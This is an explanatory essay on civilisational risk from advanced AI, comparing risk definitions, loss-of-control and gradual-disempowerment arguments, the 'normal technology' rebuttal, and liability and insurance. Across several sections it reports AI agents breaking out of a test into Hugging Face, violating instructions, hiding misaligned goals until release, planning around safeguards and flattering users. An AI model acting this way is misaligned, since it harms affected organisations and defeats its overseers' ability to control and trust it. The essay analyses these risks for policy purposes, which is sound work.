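# Civilisational risk from advanced AI and its international oversight

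## Product risk, systemic risk and civilisational risk

Civilisational risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems will cause, or help people to cause, harm so wide and lasting that no society is left unharmed to help the others recover. International oversight means any standing arrangement through which more than one state assesses AI development, sets limits on it, checks it or responds to it. Civilisational risk calls for such oversight because no company or single government can prevent a harm that crosses every border. Most harm from AI is much smaller. A hiring tool that rejects qualified women does real damage, but in one place, through one product, and within reach of existing courts. Anyone setting up oversight therefore has to sort the risks first, and the terms for doing so are inconsistent.

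### Frontier AI and where it comes from

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the agents that companies build on them. Developers train a general-purpose model on a very large body of text, images and code, so that one system can translate, write software and answer questions about chemistry. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by a panel that the General Assembly set up in 2025, defines an AI agent as a system that makes its own plans and pursues goals by itself, with whatever tools it has. For example, a chatbot can draft an email to a hotel, while an agent can also send it, read the reply, pay the deposit and change the flight. The report cites one study in which the length of the software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven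 months, and it notes a growing number of cases in which agents violated their instructions.

Very few places produce these models. According to the panel's report, the United States hosted 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China hosted 15%, and all other countries together hosted 10%. Institutions based in the United States produced 59 of that year's 107 notable models (about 55%), compared with 35 from China and 13 from the rest of the world, so the American lead was much wider in hardware than in models. Private firms accounted for 91% of the notable models. The hardware figures exclude clusters that their owners keep secret, and they show where the machines are, which may not be where their owners are based.

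The supply chain is even more concentrated. A single firm has 80% or more of the world market at several steps: ASML in Europe makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in East Asia manufactures the leading chips, and NVIDIA in the United States designs them. So a handful of governments have direct legal power over the key companies, while most other governments depend on systems that, in the panel's judgement, they can neither build nor inspect.

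### Product-level risk

A product-level risk is one that people can trace to a particular system and its maker, and can limit through testing, recalls, standards or damages. For example, if a faulty kettle thermostat causes kitchen fires, investigators can find the fault, the maker can recall the batch, the families can sue, and the next edition of the safety standard can include a test for that fault. The harm may be terrible for the people in those kitchens, but the investigators, courts and insurers can still do their work afterwards.

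Much of AI fits this pattern. The panel noted that AI tools built for a single diagnostic task fit within existing health regulation. Software can be recalled too. In the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, "recall" includes taking a system out of service or disabling its use (European Commission, *Article 3*). Recall works badly for a model whose developer has published the weights, the learned numbers that make the model run, because the developer cannot revoke copies other people have downloaded.

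A risk stops being a product risk when nobody can trace the harm to one system, or when the harm spreads faster than anyone can withdraw the system that started it. A large risk can still be a product risk. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and a defective car can be likely to cause severe harm while remaining its manufacturer's responsibility.

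### Three meanings of "systemic risk"

Writers on AI usually call the next class up "systemic risk". Broadly, the term means a risk of harm that spreads through connected systems or a whole society. It also has three narrower meanings, which classify some important cases differently.

The oldest concept of systemic risk comes from finance. Banks lend to one another, so when one fails, its creditors lose money and some may fail too. Depositors who see a run on one bank may also withdraw their money from others, which can bring down sound banks. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, trace the concept from the bank runs of the 1930s through the 2008 financial crisis. One of the most cited definitions they found, by Kaufman and Scott, concerns "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts or components". On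 this view, the danger comes from the connections between parts, so a part need not be large or advanced to bring down the rest.

Hacker and colleagues apply the idea to AI. If hundreds of applications rest on one language model, a bias in that model appears in hiring, lending and content moderation at once. Separate models can also fail together. If firms train their trading systems on similar data, those systems may all sell into the same falling market, and as in the first example, this doesn't require a frontier model.

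The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a government-backed synthesis of research on general-purpose AI, gives "systemic risks" a different meaning. According to *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), 96 experts contributed to the report. It sorts risks by how the harm begins. "Malicious use" covers deliberate harm, and "malfunctions" covers harm that a system causes without anyone intending it. "Systemic risks" come from widespread deployment and, in the paraphrase of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), "not exclusively model-level capabilities". They include job losses, the global divide in AI research, market concentration and single points of failure, environmental damage, loss of privacy and copyright infringement.

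The *International AI Safety Report* classes both single points of failure and copyright infringement as systemic risks. A banking regulator would recognise the first as systemic, but when a model reproduces a protected text, no failure spreads from one institution to another. The category also does not indicate severity, since the report puts the worst cases, such as biological and chemical attacks, under malicious use, along with offensive hacking.

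The third meaning is legal and comes from Article 3(65) of the AI Act, which confines systemic risk to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A systemic risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that other firms build on it.

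The scope of the definition depends on the word "specific", which Hacker and colleagues considered reading in three ways. If it means that the kind of risk must be absent from older models, hardly anything qualifies, because older models can also help with disinformation or hacking. If it means only that the most advanced models must have the relevant ability, the definition covers almost everything, including ordinary errors in generated text. They reluctantly settled on a middle reading, which requires the risk to be significantly greater in the most advanced models than in the rest. This scholarly interpretation does not bind courts, but it fits the text better than the alternatives.

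The definition also has awkward results. Older image generators that produce fake nude pictures of real people cause severe harm on a large scale but fall outside it. A model can also drop out of the definition because competitors have overtaken it, even though neither the model nor its use has changed. Hacker and colleagues think the legislators should have defined systemic risk broadly and then stated separately which developers owe extra duties. They are right about the drafting, because a regulator may have good reasons to spare small firms, but those reasons don't affect which models pose a risk.

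The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which experts drafted and the Union issued in July 2025, narrows the field further in practice. Its list of specified systemic risks has four entries:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks
- loss of control
- offensive hacking
- harmful manipulation

Large-scale discrimination is not on the list, but developers must still consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for other risks. Hacker and colleagues describe this as a compromise between negotiators who wanted to focus on extreme dangers and those who wanted to give rights equal attention.

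The table applies the three meanings to the same cases.

| Case | Finance | *International AI Safety Report* | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| An error in one older model makes hundreds of lenders stop lending on the same day | Yes | Yes, as a single point of failure | Probably not, since the risk is no greater in the most advanced models |
| A frontier model helps a small group to make a biological weapon | Only if the attack sets off failures across connected institutions | No, this is malicious use | Yes, if the model gives significantly more help than older ones |
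| AI replaces workers across many occupations | Not by itself | Yes, as a labour market risk | Open, since it is not among the Code's four entries |

No case gets the same answer in all three columns. Official usage outside these definitions is even looser. The UN panel applied the word "systemic" both to collusion between AI agents and to chatbots that flatter their users, so two delegations that agree to "address systemic risk" may have very different risks in mind.

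### What scholars put under the heading

Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed the academic literature to find out what researchers count as systemic risk. They adopted the AI Act's definition but interpreted it broadly to cover large-scale threats to entire societies or economies, and they acknowledged that the term is used differently in finance. They drew their search terms from the Act, its examples and a few earlier papers. In May 2024 they tested two versions of the search. About 25% of the results from the version they chose were relevant, compared with 13% from the other.

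The full search, across three academic databases, returned 1,781 documents. As Uuk and colleagues report, removing duplicates left 1,452, screening by three researchers working independently cut these to 112, and a closer check left 86. A rapid reading of the 86 produced 13 categories of risk:

- control, security and warfare
- democracy, governance, power and information
- fundamental rights and discrimination
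- economy and environment
- harms to non-humans, which includes the creation of AI capable of suffering
- irreversible change to social structures, norms and relationships

The same reading produced an alphabetical, unranked list of 50 sources of risk, which are grouped here for convenience. Some are technical, such as models that appear to share human goals during development but behave dangerously after release. Others are commercial or political, such as races between developers and dependence on a single provider.

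The list shows which risks scholars discuss, not how likely they are. Uuk and colleagues took no position on whether any of the risks is plausible, and many of the 86 documents had not been peer reviewed. The search phrases included "existential risk" and "extinction risk", so some extreme categories were to be expected. A list this broad is useful for checking a draft agreement for omissions, but much less useful for deciding what the agreement should prioritise.

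Uuk and colleagues found that systemic risks seldom have a single source and usually build up over time, more like climate change than an accident. A regulator who waits for an accident before acting, as with a product recall, will miss such harms because no single event makes the need to act obvious. The warfare category, which covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, is an exception because a weapon can do its damage in hours.

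### Civilisational and existential risk

A systemic failure can still leave someone outside it who is able to help. In 2008, governments could lend to the banking system, and when one country's electricity grid collapses, its neighbours can send engineers and generators. A civilisational risk is one that would harm every society, leaving none able to help the others. An engineered disease that shut down food supply and government on every continent would qualify, and so might a slower process in which all major states came to depend on AI systems they could no longer direct.

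Existential risk is narrower than civilisational risk, covering only human extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's potential. A worldwide collapse from which survivors rebuilt over two centuries would be civilisational but not existential. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) defines a wider term, catastrophic risk, as a risk of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, and treats existential risk as a subset of it. Civilisational risk falls between the two. An attack that killed three million people in one region would be catastrophic by Chin's definition but not civilisational, because other regions could still send doctors and food.

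The boundaries between these categories are imprecise. Chin found that writers in the field sort catastrophic and existential risks in ways that "seem to be fairly subjective", and nobody can say exactly how much damage would leave no society able to help. The distinction between civilisational and existential risk matters less to someone designing oversight than to a philosopher, because both kinds of harm call for prevention when nobody can count on outside help afterwards.

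Loss of control, which often comes up in the same discussions, means that people can no longer steer, constrain or stop an AI system. The resulting harm may be civilisational or much smaller, as when nobody can stop an agent from sending junk mail. Chin distinguishes a sudden loss of control from a gradual one, in which people hand over decisions bit by bit.

"Civilisational risk" has no agreed legal meaning. Article 3 of the AI Act defines 68 terms, but neither "civilisational risk" nor "existential risk" is among them. The Act's "systemic risk" is not a substitute for either, since the Act's examples include a chain reaction that affects a single city. A government that wants to bind others therefore has to name particular harms or abilities, as the EU's Code does in its four entries.

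### The tasks of oversight

International oversight has six tasks: to assess the risk, set limits, test models against those limits, report incidents, verify that states and companies comply, and respond when one does not.

A limit usually takes the form of a threshold. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which extra duties begin, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation at which extra duties begin, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. The EU's AI Act sets a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, above which a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Computation is far easier to measure than dangerous ability, but it is a less precise guide to how dangerous a model is.

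Independent evaluation is testing by people who do not answer to the model's developer. An incident channel is an agreed means for states or companies to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Verification means checking that a party is keeping an agreement, using methods that do not rely on trust. For example, a company's signed statement that it has stopped training a model is a report, which an inspector could begin to verify by reading the data centre's electricity meter.

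## How to tell whether an AI risk is civilisational

AI has not yet caused a civilisational harm, so officials have to classify new risks using arguments about what could happen, not comparisons with past cases. Five such arguments recur in the literature, and a reader can accept one while rejecting the others. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the fullest opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025).

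### Harm that nobody can undo

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, in "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013), and Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), start from the way people learn from mistakes. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Societies usually make a dangerous technology safe by trial and error. An accident happens, investigators find the cause, and lawmakers change the rules.
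2. This works only if the accident leaves someone able to investigate and to change the rules.
3. Some harms from advanced AI could leave nobody in that position.
4. Governments therefore have to prevent those harms before they happen even once.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. Flying, for example, became safe largely because engineers studied crashes. The third step is a claim about AI that philosophy alone can't establish.

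Bostrom takes 10¹⁶ as a cautious estimate of the future lives that extinction would prevent. On that estimate, cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) would save a hundred million lives on average. Many people distrust calculations of this kind, but a government can accept the four steps without this one, because the people now alive are reason enough.

Irreversible harm can still be local. When the last speaker of a language dies, nobody can bring the language back, but the neighbouring peoples carry on. And even if a collapse could be reversed, repairs that took two centuries would not help anyone who lived through it. The useful test is therefore whether people could repair the harm within a generation or so. Similarly, Chin notes that the EU's Code of Practice lists harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse among the features that help to identify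 a systemic risk, along with high speed and cascading effects.

### Failures that coincide

If many countries run essential services on the same few AI models, one fault or attack can hit all of them at once, leaving the countries that would have sent help in need of it themselves.

Countries that rely on the same AI model are more likely to suffer failures at the same time. Suppose ten countries run their hospital records on ten different models, and each model has a 1% chance of failing badly in a given week. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same week is 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred million trillion. If all ten countries use one model, the chance is 1%. Real cases fall between these figures because separate models often share training data and cloud providers.

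Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this argument. They recall the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when so many machines ran the same software. They also concede that a company whose AI agent controlled almost every consumer device might "take down civilization with it". They propose having more models and more developers. People who share the premise but worry mainly about loss of control often prefer fewer, so that governments can watch them all.

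The argument is weakest on duration. If a failure hits sixty countries for six hours, all sixty can start repairs when it ends. A shared failure becomes civilisational only if it outlasts stocks of food and medicine, or if it destroys something needed for repairs.

### Loss of control

Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, argues that people could lose control of an AI system if it has a misaligned goal (one that differs from what its developer or user intended), is able to act on that goal, and works in surroundings that leave it free to do so. He concludes that loss of control is becoming more likely because developers cannot yet rule out misaligned goals, capabilities are rising, and companies keep giving agents wider access to tools and networks.

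*UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (Global Issues, 2026) reports Bengio as saying that all three conditions came together in the summer of 2026, when agents in an OpenAI test broke into the online platform Hugging Face. If he is right, loss of control occurred and no society came near collapse, so loss of control alone does not show that a risk is civilisational. The argument also needs the premise that a system could keep people everywhere from stopping it for long enough to do worldwide harm.

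The evidence for that premise is indirect. The panel's experts warned that today's safeguards may stop working once agents can understand them and plan around them. That is a reason to doubt that people will always be able to stop an agent, but it does not show that an agent could resist every government at once.

### Competition without a culprit

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, in "Thinking About Risks From AI: Accidents, Misuse and Structure" (2019), observed that people usually look for either a faulty system or a malicious user. Both habits direct attention to the last step before the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to look further back, at the incentives that made the step likely. Their argument has these parts:

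1. Each competitor gains by deploying AI sooner, or by trusting it with more.
2. Each bears only part of the cost if something goes wrong.
3. A competitor that slows down alone loses ground to the others.
4. All of them can therefore end up running a risk that none of them chose, even if every system works as designed.

AI could, for example, raise the risk of nuclear war even if no engineer made a mistake. Countries deter attack partly by hiding submarines and mobile launchers that could strike back. If AI made sensor data good enough to find them, each side would have more reason to fear a first strike, and perhaps to launch one.

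Narayanan and Kapoor reply that races to the bottom are old and that governments know how to end them. American meatpackers, steamboat operators and mine owners all cut corners on safety until regulation held them responsible for the results. More recently, Waymo, a self-driving car company with a reputation for caution, did better than Cruise, which lost its licence, and Uber, which had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media went differently, partly because researchers still argue over which harms the platforms cause.

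They also doubt that countries will race to deploy unsafe AI, because the accidents would happen mostly within their own borders. They compare AI with nuclear power, which never set off an arms race as nuclear weapons did. However, their analysis excludes military AI, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe's nuclear example is military. The races they describe as having ended all took place under a government that could regulate every competitor. States have no such government above them, which is one of the limits of national law.

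### Slow accumulation

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two routes to existential catastrophe. A decisive risk ends in an open takeover by AI, for example by an uncontrollable superintelligence (a system far more capable than any person). An accumulative risk builds up from smaller harms that weaken political and economic institutions until a shock causes them to collapse. Uuk and colleagues cite her "perfect storm" scenario, in which several such harms combine to destabilise society.

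Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), argue that even the shock may be unnecessary. Their first premise is that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and filmmakers and news outlets need audiences. Their second premise is that AI could remove much of this need by doing the work more cheaply. Institutions would then have less reason to serve people, and people would have less power to make them. These changes would also reinforce one another, since companies that employ few people could still lobby the government that writes labour law. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humanity could permanently lose its influence without any AI system malfunctioning or seizing power.

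The first premise is only partly true. Norway's government could live on oil money for years without much help from taxpayers, yet it still answers to voters. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and several oil states that were undemocratic beforehand have stayed that way. The argument is therefore strongest where institutions are already weak. A slow process would also give people time to notice the change and reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues use competition to explain why they wouldn't, since a firm or country that keeps people in charge may lose to one that doesn't.

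### The opposing case: AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI a major technology and compare it to electricity. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they reduce their view to the claim that a long causal chain leads from a new AI capability to a change in society, and that people can intervene at many points along it. Their case has four main parts.

**Slow diffusion.** Inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to use the product are separate stages, and each limits how quickly AI spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their future, such as who will commit a crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. There are good reasons for this caution. The health software company Epic built a sepsis detection tool that looked accurate in internal tests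 but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tool had been using the treatment to predict the illness.

Adoption is slow in safer fields too. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Factories took nearly 40 years to gain much from electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and how people worked. If AI follows the same pattern, societies will usually find a fault in a system before they depend on it everywhere.

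**Control without perfect alignment.** Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep rising, but they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People decide how much power to give a capable system. They can restrict its access, record what it does and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a limit. A system also has to perform well on small tasks before anyone trusts it with large ones. For example, if an owner tells a robot to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible and it steals them, the owner will switch it off long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory.

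For this reason they call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and further research could settle whether it is. Similarly, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. They do not call nuclear war speculative, because no measurement could settle whether it will happen.

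A request for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether the email is for marketing or for stealing passwords. An attacker can combine harmless steps into a harmful whole, and the model may be used for only one of them. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that training models to refuse such requests will always be a weak defence. They would put the main defences at later stages of an attack, in email filters, secure browsers and checks on people who buy the materials for biological weapons.

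Resilience is the capacity of a system to absorb harm and keep working. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer it to what they call nonproliferation, which includes licences to build powerful models and bans on publishing model weights. They think nonproliferation would fail because the knowledge is already widespread, and that trying it would leave the world dependent on a few companies, with few other defences ready if someone stole the weights. They favour early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, which would be useful whichever side is right about superintelligence. They also cautiously support open models, though they admit that these could make a superintelligence harder to control.

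In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that controls on nuclear weapons have worked to some degree because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck, and that AI has no equivalent. The claim about AI is too strong, since only one firm makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips. But chips limit who can train a new frontier model much more than who can run an existing one, so Narayanan and Kapoor have a good point about models whose weights are already public.

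### Replies

The AI Futures Project is the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply to *AI as Normal Technology*, disputes six claims, including that AI will spread slowly, that there are limits on how fast it can progress, and that control is enough without alignment. It also argues against setting speculative risks aside.

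Much of this disagreement is over recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Scott Alexander, who wrote for the AI Futures side, treats it as central. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a system can't remove bottlenecks in the outside world, such as the time a drug trial takes, by improving its own design. However, they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement is achieved. A reader who expects it soon should therefore give their case less weight.

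Another reply disputes the historical comparison. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) says that Narayanan and Kapoor infer from AI's gradual effects that it is continuous with past technologies, and from this that it is normal. The essay calls this a non sequitur, since the effects may be gradual only at first. This is a fair criticism of their prediction, because a slow change and an accelerating one can look the same in the early years. It weakens their policy advice less. The essay allows that the advice may be correct, because strong defences are even more urgent if the technology is abnormal.

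The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's economic argument but rejected their argument about safety. In their 2026 reply, they wrote that slow diffusion does not protect against misuse, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Someone who wants to attack a hospital can start tonight, even if the hospital itself takes five years to choose a diagnostic tool. Their case on misuse therefore depends entirely on resilience. They acknowledge that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and that the American government has a poor record of paying for such defences. A government that is unlikely to fund resilience properly faces an awkward choice, because it may never carry out what could be the better policy.

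### What 2026 supports and what it strains

The economic predictions have held up so far. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan cited Thompson's own figures, which showed average economic growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in some jobs that looked easy to automate. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan still expected the main effects over "decades, not months or years". One ordinary year cannot confirm a forecast about decades, but it is evidence against predictions of sudden mass unemployment.

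The evidence on self-improvement is thinner. The list of essays by Narayanan and Kapoor in *At a glance* includes one from August 2026 that found AI agents unable to do open-ended AI research "yet", based on early evidence from two case studies. "Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?" (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) reported that agents did all the engineering on research questions from unpublished papers, but that the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases can't rule out much, and engineering is a large part of AI research.

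Some of their forecasts are hard to score. They predicted that AI would not clearly outperform trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They discount experiments in which people donate a small bonus to charity, because people often do so willingly. An AI system could therefore become a better fundraiser than any professional without proving their forecast wrong.

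The Hugging Face incident casts doubt on the claim that risks arise when companies deploy AI rather than when they develop it. The agents did their damage during a test, when Narayanan and Kapoor expect developers to catch bad behaviour. Testing can't prevent harm that spreads beyond the test while it is still running. But according to Global Issues, the UN panel also found that basic cybersecurity practices, which the two recommend, had been overlooked. The incident is therefore evidence that organisations apply ordinary controls less reliably than Narayanan and Kapoor expect, and some evidence that those controls are worth applying.

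Narayanan and Kapoor's position had moved a little by November 2026. A year earlier, they had called the field "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) listed its prospects among the things that need evidence, though they still said that human and organisational change would set the pace.

### Five questions

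The arguments on both sides suggest five questions to ask about any particular risk:

- **Can the harm be undone?** Count only repairs that people could finish within about a generation, using means they would still have.
- **Does it strike everywhere at once?** "At once" means faster than unharmed places could organise help.
- **Is anyone outside it?** Look for a society that would escape serious harm and could assist the others.
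- **Can one maker's recall stop it?** If so, and if the recall comes in time, it is a product risk.
- **Does it grow without a single fault?** If so, an incident report will never reveal it, and somebody has to watch the trend.

An official should decide by the question about outsiders rather than add up the answers as a score, because a risk is civilisational when there are no outsiders. The questions about repair and timing help to answer that question. The question about a single fault shows how to watch for a harm but does not measure its size.

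| Case | Can it be undone? | Everywhere at once? | Anyone outside? | Can a recall stop it? | Grows without a fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring tool | Mostly | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Outage at a dominant provider | Mostly | Among its customers | Yes, if others have a fallback | No | No |
| Model that helps make a pathogen | No | Depends on the pathogen | Disputed | No, once the help is given | No |
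| Agents beyond their operators' control | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Only while the operator runs every copy | Disputed |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Early on, yes; later, disputed | No | Disputed | No | Yes |

A biased hiring tool is clearly not a civilisational risk. A court can order the employer to reconsider the rejected applicants, and the maker can withdraw the tool. If hundreds of employers use the same model, a candidate may face the same bias from all of them, which makes the risk systemic. It is still not civilisational, because the courts and the rest of the economy keep working.

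**The outage** shows a limit of the recall question. The harm comes from losing the product, so withdrawing it would only make things worse. The question that matters here is whether hospitals and banks can work without the provider, which a government can test by having them switch it off for a day. Some countries may cope well and others badly. The outage would become civilisational only if essential services nearly everywhere failed together and stayed down.

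Whether a pathogen poses a civilisational risk depends heavily on its biology. Anthrax doesn't normally pass from person to person, so an attack with it would leave other regions free to help. A contagious virus could reach every continent. Chin classes the reach of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as "internalized", meaning the harm falls mainly on those directly involved. That label doesn't fit a contagious disease, because most of its victims would have nothing to do with the attack.

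Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about biological weapons is already online. Their objection doesn't change the answers to the five questions, which are about the extent of the harm rather than its cause. A pandemic that reached every society would be civilisational even if AI had contributed only a little. How much a model adds does matter when a government decides whether to limit the model or the supply of materials. Either way, the problem crosses borders, because an attacker who can't buy synthetic DNA in a country that screens orders may find a seller in one that doesn't.

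People disagree most about the agents. The UN panel treated the summer incident as a warning about loss of control. A critic quoted in Common Dreams rejected that phrase, arguing that it confuses autonomy with a faulty reward function, the scoring rule that defines success for a system in training. On this view, the developer has a defect to fix. The two accounts are compatible, since a faulty reward function can give a system a misaligned goal.

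An official can assess the risk by asking whether the operator can find and shut down every copy of the system, without settling the argument over the word "control". A recall may still work if all the copies run on the developer's own machines, but it won't if agents have copied themselves elsewhere or the weights are public. The loss-of-control argument still needs the premise that agents could then do enough damage to leave no society able to help, and informed people disagree about whether they could.

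Gradual loss of human influence involves no faulty product or moment of attack. Narayanan and Kapoor think such slow harms are unlikely to be existential, but still extremely serious and more important than sudden catastrophes. A country that kept people in charge might also remain prosperous enough to help its neighbours. Kulveit and colleagues would say that no country can hold out for long, because competition pushes each one to follow the others. No one has tested either prediction.

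The answer also depends on when an official asks. A tax office that hands its assessments to an AI system this year can take them back next year, while the assessors are still on the staff. Ten years later, those assessors may have retired with no one trained to replace them. Reviewers could truthfully call the step reversible every year until the year it no longer was. A better check would be for the office to do a month's assessments without the system every few years.

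## Whether product law, liability and national rules are enough

Countries already have product-safety rules, courts and insurance markets. A new international body is worth creating only where these fail, and each fails in different circumstances.

### Product-safety rules

Product-safety regulation has two stages. Before a sale, the maker shows through a conformity assessment that the product meets set requirements. For a lift or a pacemaker, an outside body usually checks the evidence too. After the sale, inspectors watch for accidents and can order a repair or a recall. The EU's AI Act uses the same method for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, but *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (Axios, August 2026) described those rules as still to come.

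Product testing depends on knowing what the product is for. An inspector can test a hiring tool on a thousand old applications, because people broadly agree on what a good answer looks like. A general-purpose model has no fixed use, so no list of tests covers everything people will do with it.

A bigger problem is that rules that begin at the point of sale don't reach a model its developer is still testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, when there was no product on the market to recall. The EU's separate rules for general-purpose models partly fill this gap.

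### Negligence and strict liability

Liability law applies even without a list of specific requirements. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung point out in Lawfare that tort law (the law of compensation for wrongful harm) puts a general duty of reasonable care on everyone. Frontier developers therefore already face claims if their carelessness injures people or damages property.

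However, the claimant normally has to prove carelessness, which Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, expects to be extremely difficult. The claimant must identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, he explains in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, and under current American law "don't build it" does not count as one. If nobody knows how to make a certain kind of agent safe, a company that deploys one anyway may not be negligent.

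Strict liability removes this hurdle by making the company pay even if it was careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, activities to which courts already apply the rule. But Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to extend the rule to AI makers if the courts regard AI as socially useful.

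The Hugging Face breach could have tested all this in court, but the company's chief executive said it would not sue for the time being. Weil, quoted in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, observed that OpenAI would have been liable if one of its employees had broken in. For now, the law treats an AI agent differently. According to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), the victim has the same duties as after any cyberattack, such as reporting the breach, but it is much less clear who is legally responsible for the agent. Calo thinks the next defendant will find it harder to claim that such an escape was unforeseeable.

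Negligence law can also discourage a company from investigating its own systems, because the records may become evidence against it. For this reason, the July 2026 essay *We should push for no fault liability* proposes that the law treat an AI system's acts as the company's own, regardless of who was at fault.

Ordinary law is handling smaller harms better than its critics suggest. Willison's *AI and Liability* (2026) notes a German ruling that held Google liable for errors in its AI-written search summaries. An EU directive that takes effect in December 2026 makes it easier to claim compensation for defective commercial AI software. Claimants also don't always have to explain how a model works internally. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, gave Axios the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light, where a court can infer fault from the event alone.

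### The liability gap

Now suppose the courts did adopt strict liability, and that every claimant won. A gap would remain wherever the possible harm was larger than the company. Take a firm worth $1 trillion whose system has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $50 trillion of harm. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic holds for any similar case:

- **Expected harm:** 0.1% of $50 trillion, or $50 billion a year.
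- **Expected liability:** 0.1% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion a year, because the firm can't pay out more than it has.

The firm bears a fiftieth of the risk it creates. Suppose a safety measure would halve the danger at a cost of $5 billion a year. It would prevent $25 billion a year in expected harm, but a firm that considers only money would reject it because the firm's own share of that saving is only $500 million.

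Economists call a firm judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it causes. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) summarises the economist Steven Shavell's finding that parties ignore any possible liability beyond their assets. A start-up becomes judgment-proof at a much lower level of harm than a large firm does. With $2 million in the bank, for example, it is judgment-proof against a $10 million claim.

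The example leaves out motives other than money, such as directors' wish to protect themselves and their families from a catastrophe. But it is generous to liability law in assuming that working courts would still exist afterwards to collect the trillion. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for compensation to be feasible.

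### Insurance

An insurer charges for a risk before anything goes wrong. It can also inspect the policyholder, set conditions and refuse cover, much as a regulator would. But people with insurance have less reason to be careful, an effect known as moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) examines when the inspections outweigh the moral hazard. Some insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for research, while others have underpriced risks to win customers or rewarded superficial compliance.

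Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks insurance could make frontier developers more careful, but that this won't happen through the market alone. He wants governments to require cover for catastrophic losses, which ordinary policies tend to exclude, and to encourage the few large developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Each developer would then lose money if another had a disaster, giving it a reason to ask about the others' precautions.

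The sums are still too small to cover the harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests adding catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if the disaster happens, and spreading a bankrupt firm's unpaid liability over the rest of the industry. But five firms like the one in the example would have $5 trillion if they pooled everything they owned, which is a tenth of the harm.

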